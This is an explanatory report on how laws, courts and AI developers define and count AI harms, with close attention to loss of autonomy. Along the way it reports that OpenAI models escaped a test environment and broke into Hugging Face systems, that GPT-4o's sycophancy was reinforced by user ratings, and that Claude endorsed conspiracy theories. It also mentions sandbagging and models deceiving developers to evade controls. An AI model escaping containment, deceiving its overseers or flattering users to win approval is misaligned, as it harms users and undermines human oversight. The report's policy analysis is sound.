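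The method appears to come from *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note written for the Commission's research department. The note is not official EU guidance, so organisations covered by Article 27 don't have to use its scale.

### The four systemic risks

The AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind leading chatbots. Their developers must evaluate the models, conduct adversarial testing, reduce risks and report serious incidents to the Commission (Foo, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*). These duties have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone them.

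The law defines systemic risk broadly enough to include effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns this into more specific work. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but those who don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, such as helping someone make a weapon
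- **loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- **cyber offence**, such as automating attacks on computer systems
- **harmful manipulation**, the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting

The last of these brings autonomy and epistemic harm into a legal framework that is otherwise mostly about weapons, hacking and loss of control. The Code mentions influence over several turns of conversation and influence that people can't reasonably detect. But its definition covers only the targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That easily includes a chatbot that helps a foreign government mislead voters, but it fits poorly when a chatbot gradually makes millions of users less willing to trust their own judgement, because nobody is pursuing a strategy to distort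 their beliefs.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society. A developer could add loss of judgement to its own list, but it is also free to decide that the risk isn't systemic, which it can't do for the four named risks.

Incident reports for these models can cover more than the four risks. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to mental or physical health and breaches of fundamental rights. Serious cybersecurity breaches must be reported within five days.

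The best-known incident under these rules so far is a cyberattack. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A regulator can ask for a count after the fact, but only if it knows which kinds of incident to ask about.

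### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

American states have set much narrower tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by the amount of computing power used in training. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing *catastrophic risk* and summarise their assessments when they release a model. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines such a risk by three tests, all of which must be met:

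1. **Amount of harm.** The model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
2. **Event.** The harm would come from a single incident.
3. **Conduct.** The model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

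New York's final RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in the value of company shares does not count as property damage.

The following invented cases show how the tests work together.

| Invented case | Would it meet the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent, acting without supervision, attacks a hospital network and 60 patients die | Yes | One incident, more than 50 deaths, and a cyberattack |
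| A companion chatbot encourages suicide in separate conversations, and 60 users die over two years | Probably not | The deaths come from separate incidents, and the conduct is not clearly on the list |
| An image generator produces demeaning pictures of a religious minority, and 100 million people see them | No | Nobody dies or is seriously injured, and no property is lost |
| Ten million users gradually lose the ability to tell reliable news from false news | No | There is no death, injury, property loss or single incident |

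The dignity and epistemic harms in the table can't reach the law's threshold at any scale, because it is measured in deaths and dollars. If a billion people saw the demeaning pictures, the total would still be zero on both measures. A hospital attack ten times as large, by contrast, would kill 600 people and exceed the threshold by more. The suicides are deaths, which the threshold does measure, but the event and conduct tests exclude them.

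Both states also require developers to report *critical safety incidents*. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or bodily injury caused by loss of control or by unauthorised access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Only one category doesn't require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states will publish summaries of the reports, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. A low total will show little about AI harm in general.

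How narrow a law is depends on more than its casualty threshold. The original RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) set a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but it also required reports of some incidents that showed an increased risk of such harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and the failure of important technical controls. An early draft of SB 53 also had a threshold of more than 100 people, but the harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, which might have let someone add up related harms over time. The final law halved the casualty figure and kept only "single incident".

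There are good arguments for a narrow definition. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York objected that the original RAISE Act bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it would be unfair to fine a company for misunderstanding a vague rule. Judges can also count deaths more consistently than they can decide whether a chatbot has weakened someone's autonomy. Industry has complained that many terms in the EU's broader definition are vague or undefined (DLA Piper, 2025).

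California's legislature also wanted to limit costs for smaller companies while alerting the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that only about five to eight companies fall under SB 53. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals concern matters such as bias and discrimination, so SB 53 alone doesn't show that California ignores social harms.

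These arguments apply more strongly to burdensome duties than to a brief notice that something happened. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents identically, and that the definition may not cover even the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in caused no injuries and limited financial loss, and it is unclear whether the models' behaviour amounted to deception or showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials would often need a report to answer such questions, but under these laws the duty to report depends on the answers.

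Arnold and Llerena suggest broader categories for brief reports and narrower ones for more demanding disclosures. They would reduce the reporting burden through periodic reports, confidentiality and later deadlines for less urgent cases. Their proposals focus on dangerous capabilities and security failures, so they would not by themselves get dignity or epistemic harms counted. But the same division could work for those harms. For instance, a company could report the total number of complaints about manipulation each year and provide a full investigation only when the total rose sharply.

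### Laws about relationships with chatbots

A separate California law, SB 243, covers some of the missing harms. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet users' social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

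From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. They must also describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts and use evidence-based methods to measure such thoughts.

The referral count will cover conversations that no newspaper would report, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose an operator made 2,000 referrals one year and 4,000 the next. Twice as many users may have been in distress, or the operator may have doubled its users or improved its software. A fall could mean that users were doing better or that the chatbot was missing more warning signs. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without the number of users and an independent estimate of how many were at risk. The law also doesn't require operators to count users who have become dependent on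 a chatbot or withdrawn from their friends, although relationships are central to its definition of a companion.

China has gone further in naming these harms. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft banned services from damaging users' dignity or mental health through verbal abuse or emotional manipulation, and from steering them into unreasonable decisions. It also barred providers from designing a service to replace human contact, control users' psychology or make them addicted.

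The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. Providers would also have had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would have needed a safety assessment. It would have covered matters such as hours of use, users' ages and how well the provider identified people at high risk.

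Companies would then have to measure dependence, but the draft did not settle how. Hours of use are the easiest figure to collect but a poor indicator of dependence, as the earlier example of the translator showed. A better measure might require reading intimate conversations, which would create a privacy risk. The draft also banned content that endangers national security and rumours that disturb economic or social order. A government can use a category such as "misleading information" to protect people's ability to judge, or to stop them from hearing criticism.

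### How a court divided the same false alert

In the United States, anyone who sues for damages in federal court must show a *concrete* harm, even if a company has broken a law that gives them the right to sue. The Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how much this requirement can change the number of people counted as harmed.

TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold businesses an alert for customers whose names matched a US government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Its software compared only first and last names, so it flagged many people who merely shared a name with someone on the list. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing such an alert. Ramirez sued under a law that requires credit bureaus to take reasonable steps to be accurate, on behalf of himself and 8,184 other people with the alert in their files.

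During the seven months the case examined, TransUnion sent businesses reports on 1,853 of these people. The Court found that they had suffered a concrete harm, similar to defamation, and no justice disagreed. It ruled five to four that the other 6,332, about 77% of the group, could not recover damages for the false alerts. Their files contained the same kind of alert, but there was no evidence that TransUnion had sent their reports to anyone in that period. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their position to that of someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer.

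The 6,332 class members also argued that they had faced a risk of future harm. The majority answered that the risk had not materialised, and that they could not claim distress because they had not shown that they knew about the alerts. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, argued that it was enough that TransUnion had violated a right Congress gave each person. Justice Elena Kagan added that the risk was not very speculative, because TransUnion was in the business of selling credit reports.

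An analyst counting people wrongly linked to terrorists would record 8,185 cases, but one who followed the Court would record 1,853. The larger number is right if the wrong is the label itself, while the smaller one is better if the wrong is its effect on a person's reputation. The smaller number also depends on which seven months the case covered.

The majority accepted that some intangible harms, such as damage to reputation and the disclosure of private information, can be concrete because they resemble harms that courts have long recognised. A user who had slowly lost the habit of independent judgement would struggle to find a traditional equivalent, and might have to sue over something else, such as lost income. The ruling restricts lawsuits but does not stop governments from requiring companies to report harms that no court would compensate.

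### Governments change the categories

Governments have also changed which risks their own experts work on. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI *Security* Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented the change as a way to protect citizens and support economic growth.

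A specialist institute has a reasonable case for this choice because it can work with intelligence agencies on weapons and cyberattacks in ways that universities can't, and many outside researchers already study bias. Since changing its name, the institute has still done some work on less tangible harms, including studies of persuasion by AI and people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Companies use this framework voluntarily to decide which risks to examine, so a deleted topic could disappear from their internal checklists without any change in the law. The administration said it wanted to protect free speech and ensure that the AI systems the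 government buys reflect objective truth instead of "social engineering agendas".

The concern about free speech is serious, because officials who define misinformation can be wrong or partisan. But officials must still make similar judgements after the word is removed. The same plan called for federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are objective and free from top-down ideological bias, and an official who checks for such bias must decide which answers are accurate and which are slanted. A chatbot's false claim about an election might once have been recorded as misinformation. An agency could now record it as ideological bias, or leave it out if the error favoured neither side.

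## Which harms do AI companies test for before release?

AI companies also decide for themselves what to test. The leading companies have catastrophic-risk policies that list a few dangerous capabilities and commit the company to act if a model reaches a set level of one of them. Companies also test for many other problems, such as hate speech and factual errors, and publish the results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. A poor result on one of these other tests may delay a release, but companies usually don't say in advance how poor it would have to be.

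### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks model capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" level. If a model reaches High, OpenAI commits not to release it without safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

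OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria below. The last column applies the criteria to the gradual loss of autonomy among people who let a chatbot make more and more of their decisions, a harm that OpenAI did not discuss in these terms.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does a slow loss of autonomy meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Partly. It is easy to see how people could lose the habit of deciding, but harder to trace a path from there to severe harm as OpenAI defines it |
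| Measurable | Tests of the model's capabilities closely track the potential for the harm | Not at present. The harm depends on what happens to users over months |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Only through its side effects, such as costly decisions |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 | Arguably. Advertisers and social media already steer people, but not through cheap personal conversation |
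| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it | Not instantaneous. Whether it is irremediable is disputed |

Slow harms can meet OpenAI's severity test more easily than California's definition of catastrophic risk, because OpenAI doesn't require a single incident. If a billion people each lost $200 through worse decisions, the $200 billion total could qualify. But OpenAI would be measuring the financial loss rather than the loss of autonomy.

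The measurability test is practical because a company can't set a threshold for something it can't measure. But it can also keep even a serious harm off the list when the science is immature. OpenAI partly allows for this with a second list of "research categories", capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, *sandbagging* (when a model deliberately underperforms on a test), and "long-range autonomy", which again refers to the model's autonomy.

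The fifth criterion is the hardest to apply because people have to want a remedy before they will use one. Someone who has lost confidence in their own judgement can probably regain it with practice, so the harm looks remediable, but a person whose preferences have adapted may see nothing to fix. A population that a very persuasive model had won over may not see anything to fix either.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

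The first version of the framework, from December 2023, did track persuasion. Its Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In one of OpenAI's persuasion tests, human raters compared models' arguments with replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and OpenAI's best models did better than at least 80% of the human replies. Persuasion could therefore be measured to some extent, although a test of single arguments can't show how a year of conversations affects someone.

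In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether, without even making it a research category. It gave three reasons:

- Persuasion risks did not fit the new criteria.
- Many of them needed solutions across society, such as technical standards and laws that help people tell where a piece of content came from.
- Other policies already covered them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations into influence operations.

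Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected outside reactions to the company's decision to give persuasion risks lower priority. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be far more dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to do this while language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems seemed to be getting closer to posing it.

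An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change, telling Goldman and Kahn that manipulation is difficult to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. He has a point about influence operations. A persuasive paragraph about taxes may be harmless when one honest campaigner posts it but harmful when 10,000 fake accounts do, and a test of the model can't distinguish these cases. OpenAI can look for the fake accounts after release.

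This defence doesn't cover a slow loss of autonomy among ordinary users. Terms of service restrict what customers may do with a model, but a customer who asks it for advice every evening breaks no rule, so investigators looking for misuse would have no reason to examine those conversations.

The EU's Code of Practice later led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how it meets its legal duties in Europe and California. The document covers the Code's four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI has set out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It also repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Like the Code's definition, its examples of manipulation concern coordinated campaigns,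 such as influence operations and election interference, rather than the manipulation of customers who ask for everyday advice.

OpenAI is changing its Preparedness Framework. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building. The reasons were the break-in at Hugging Face and the cyber capabilities of a new model, Astra. Neither concerns persuasion, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses the same three tracked categories.

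### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic track

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the new threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro that November, Google assessed the model and concluded that it had not reached the threshold.

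Two leading companies therefore disagreed, within six months, about whether manipulation is a risk to test for before release. Google's decision weakens the argument that such tests are impractical. But Google limited its threshold to misuse, high stakes and severe harm, which excludes most of the ways a chatbot could harm a lonely user.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The versions in force in 2025 set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI that could carry out or greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic acknowledged in a note that highly persuasive models could be a risk, but thought the capability was not well enough understood to make a commitment. It still measured some related behaviour, and reported how Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions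 in simulated conversations. The policy did not require Anthropic to take any particular action if the results were bad.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Users soon noticed that the model agreed with nearly everything. In one widely shared screenshot, it praised someone who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

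OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post on 2 May. The company trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model receives scores for its answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new score had weakened the influence of its main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the problem worse in some cases.

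The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding and general usefulness gave good results.
- Safety tests looked mainly for direct harm from a malicious user or from bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- In a small trial, some users received the new model and others the old one, and those with the new model seemed to like it.
- Expert testers tried the model by hand. Some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

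OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few testers. It relied on the results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial could not have caught the problem, because people tend to like a model more when it flatters them. Users' approval rose as the harm got worse, so it was a misleading measure of quality, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The testers' unease was better evidence, even though nobody had measured it.

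OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testing by hand, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, including those with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the figures looked good. In August it published sycophancy scores with GPT-5. On a test where lower is better, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145.

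OpenAI also admitted that it had not paid enough attention to people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It already knew about a related risk. Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024) reports that the system card for the original GPT-4o included a section on emotional reliance, after early testers used language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model. By the following spring OpenAI had researchers working on the subject, but it had not made their work part of the release process.

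### Counting emotional reliance

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its tests in October 2025, more than a year after it had named the risk. For the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a language model checked whether ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations broke the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. By November, OpenAI had made this test and one for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania part of its standard safety review before a release.

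This test measures a hazard. It can show that a chatbot told a user it was the only friend they needed, but not whether the user then stopped seeing other people. Users could also come to depend on a chatbot that follows every rule, simply because it is patient, pleasant and available at any hour.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress or attachment in a given week:

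| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People, if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The last column uses the number of weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given earlier that month. Unlike incident databases, these figures have a known number of users to divide by. Only OpenAI could have produced them, because nobody else can search the conversations.

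OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and searching real use for matches. Its guide for emotional reliance separated healthy use from worrying signs, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company warned that the estimates could change significantly, because small differences in method have large effects when the cases are so rare.

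If the method wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 users who have no unusual attachment, those mistakes alone would make up about 0.1% of all users, or two-thirds of the 0.15% in the table. The true figure would then be nearer 0.05%. The method could just as well miss users who are very attached to a chatbot, since they don't necessarily tell it so. OpenAI did not publish the error rates that would let outsiders correct the estimate.

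A weekly share also doesn't show how long the attachment lasts. The 1.2 million people could be mostly the same every week or a different group each time. Lasting attachment in the same people would be far more worrying for autonomy, while a changing group would mean many more people are affected over a year.

After consulting more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's replies missed its standards 65–80% less often across the sensitive subjects. On OpenAI's difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, the new version of GPT-5 followed the rules 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the August version. These results depend on judgements on which experts sometimes differ. Clinicians who graded the same replies agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

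The improvement did not hold for every later model. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 had improved especially on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, where the scores of GPT-5.1, released the month before, had been lower. Evidently a lower score on a test in the safety review doesn't necessarily stop a release, though OpenAI may have judged that the scores were good enough.

### What the 2026 system cards test

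OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, shows how much the tests have advanced. The table lists some of the tests most closely related to the three kinds of harm, along with cyberattack tests for comparison.

| Harm | Closest tests | Indicator | Could a poor result delay release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Hateful requests that combine text and images | Share of replies classed as safe | Possibly, but the card gives no fixed level |
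| Autonomy | Emotional reliance in users under 18 | How well replies follow OpenAI's rules for teenagers | Possibly, as part of the safety review |
| Epistemic | False statements, in cases that users had flagged | Accuracy of the new model's replies | Yes, under OpenAI's promise of May 2025, but with no fixed level |
| Epistemic | Misleading users about coding work or a broken search tool | Whether the model deceives the user | Yes, under the same promise |
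| Cyberattacks, for comparison | Finding and exploiting unknown security flaws | Whether the model reaches High or Critical | Yes, until OpenAI has adequate safeguards |

Several of these tests address weaknesses in older benchmarks. OpenAI builds its main safety tests from difficult examples of real use, and in some conversations no single message reveals the danger. It also simulates users in its mental health tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models, includes the same kinds of test and another mental health benchmark.

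Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, on all six tests for teenagers, including the one for emotional reliance. OpenAI cautions that these scores come from unusually hard cases and don't show how often the behaviour occurs. OpenAI also states in the card that models should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. All these tests grade only what the model writes, so they don't measure what happens to its users.

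Sycophancy is harder to find. The table of contents OpenAI published with the card has headings for hallucinations, deception and many kinds of misaligned behaviour, but none for sycophancy in the sections on safety, health, hallucinations or alignment. OpenAI may still measure it under another name or for internal use, but readers would have trouble finding out whether Astra flatters people more than GPT-5 did.

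Cyberattack testing shows how much difference a threshold makes. When OpenAI suspected that Astra might have reached the Critical level, it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which used roughly 20% extra computing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached Critical, the first to do so. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards.

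A company has good reasons to treat a model that can break into well-protected systems as more urgent than one that scores slightly worse on emotional reliance. But part of that difference in urgency comes from having agreed in advance what hacking result would be too dangerous. For emotional reliance, the card compares Astra with an earlier model. Each new model can improve on the last without anyone having decided what level is acceptable.

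### What other developers write down

Most AI models come from smaller developers who have no such policies. Many of them share their models on Hugging Face with a *model card*, a short description of what the model does and what could go wrong. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected about 461,000 of these cards in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections were the blank template. That left 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, with anything substantial about risk.

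The team used a language model to sort the risks in these cards into seven categories, and did the same with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
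| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about faults they could find by testing the model, such as biased output or trouble with long texts. They rarely mentioned fraud or other misuse. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot and suggest that developers struggle to foresee how other people will use a model. One card for a video generator listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". Realistic faces could lead to many harms, but listing the risk this way doesn't help anyone prevent a particular one.

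But the two columns measure different things. A model card lists possible harms, and a developer can warn about fraud in one line while describing ten kinds of bias. The incidents are events that journalists chose to report. Overreliance is hard to notice both in a test of the model and in the news, so its small share of both lists is not independent evidence that it is rare. In a third list, of 967 risks that researchers described, overreliance and loss of agency made up 7%.

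The categories also affect the result. When Rao and colleagues sorted the same model cards by Weidinger and colleagues' six areas, the share for representation and toxicity rose to more than 62%. That list has no category for system failures, so the language model put many of them under toxicity. The shares of incidents differed too. Velázquez and colleagues sorted an earlier version of the AI Incident Database by the six areas and found that "human autonomy and integrity" was one of the two most common categories, while its nearest equivalent in the table accounts for 2%.

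## How can loss of autonomy be measured?

To measure loss of autonomy, researchers study what people write to chatbots, how models answer test questions, whether people change their minds after a conversation, and how users' habits and feelings develop over weeks. None of these measures directly shows whether a choice was someone's own, and a chatbot can look harmless on one and worrying on another.

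### Reading real conversations

The largest attempt so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 1.5 million conversations, chosen at random from Anthropic's records of one week of consumer traffic on Claude.ai in December 2025. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

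Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. In *reality distortion*, a chatbot leads the person to think the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. In *value-judgement distortion*, the person knows the facts but gives in to pressure they don't notice to rank economic needs above the environment. In *action distortion*, the person still wants to protect the forest but is short of time, asks a chatbot to write a public comment, and submits it even though it doesn't express that view.

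This definition conflicts with some of the philosophical views described earlier. The standard is a person's own values within their circumstances, so even a prisoner can count as empowered, which Brison would reject. The definition also excludes most lost skills. Someone who uses GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered, because they can still judge and act on their values.

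A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the study mainly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to distortion, which this report calls a hazard. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated the potential for each type of distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the rating was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs of *actualised* distortion, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

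Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic reports the other two severe rates as 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000.

| Type of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Severe potential, per million conversations | Actualised, per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms delusional beliefs or makes up information | 760 | 480 |
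| Value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | About 480 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life | About 170 | 180 |

The last column can exceed the one before it because it includes conversations with only moderate potential. All the figures count conversations, not people, so a few very dependent users could account for many of the conversations.

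To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales: the three types of distortion and four conditions that might make them more likely, such as attachment to the AI. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A one-level error matters a lot on a four-level scale. Moderate potential for reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so if Opus wrongly raised one in ten moderate cases to severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 760 severe cases. Opus may also have missed severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

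The differences between topics are large enough to hold even if the measurements are quite inaccurate. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development. Claude often told users whether a partner was manipulative or gave them a complete script for texting back, usually at their request. Anthropic concluded that people were mostly giving up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with it.

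In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them. A company that trained a model on such ratings could accidentally reward the behaviour, as with the flattering GPT-4o update.

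In one group of about 50 actualised cases, people sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and then came back upset. A typical comment was "I should have listened to my own intuition." In another group of similar size, people acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, for example by ending relationships or preparing public announcements, and most of them still believed the theories.

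Regret is a useful but imperfect sign of lost autonomy, because it also depends on how things turn out. A man may regret sending a message that expressed exactly what he felt if it gets him rejected. He may not regret sending a scripted message that sounds nothing like him if it wins him a second date.

This also helps explain why finding no actualised value-judgement distortion is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. With no cases in a random sample of 1.5 million, the rate of detectable cases is probably below about 2 per million. But a case was detectable only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation. People who have adopted a chatbot's values have no reason to complain, and those who realise it years later are unlikely to return to the old chat. If the method detects one case in 100, the true rate could be as high as 200 per million. The actual detection rate is unknown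 because the team found no confirmed example on which to test this classifier. The model evidently did flag some cases in the rated conversations, because the paper reports how users rated them.

Records like these come from real life, and no laboratory study can match their scale. But the analysis treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow someone who delegates a little more every month. The ratings also depend on how researchers phrase their questions to the model. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude conversations through the same kind of privacy-preserving tool. Some questions that had worked well on a public dataset produced misleading categories on Claude's data, and such errors are hard to catch when no one is allowed to read the conversations.

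One of those groups, from Stanford, found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations it studied. In nearly three-quarters, however, they set the direction themselves, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote. Delegation alone is therefore a poor indicator of lost autonomy. Making the final decision is also a poor indicator of control, since everyone who regretted a scripted message had sent it themselves. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that people can retain the final choice over whether to use a text without really controlling the action it carries out.

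### Testing how models treat users' choices

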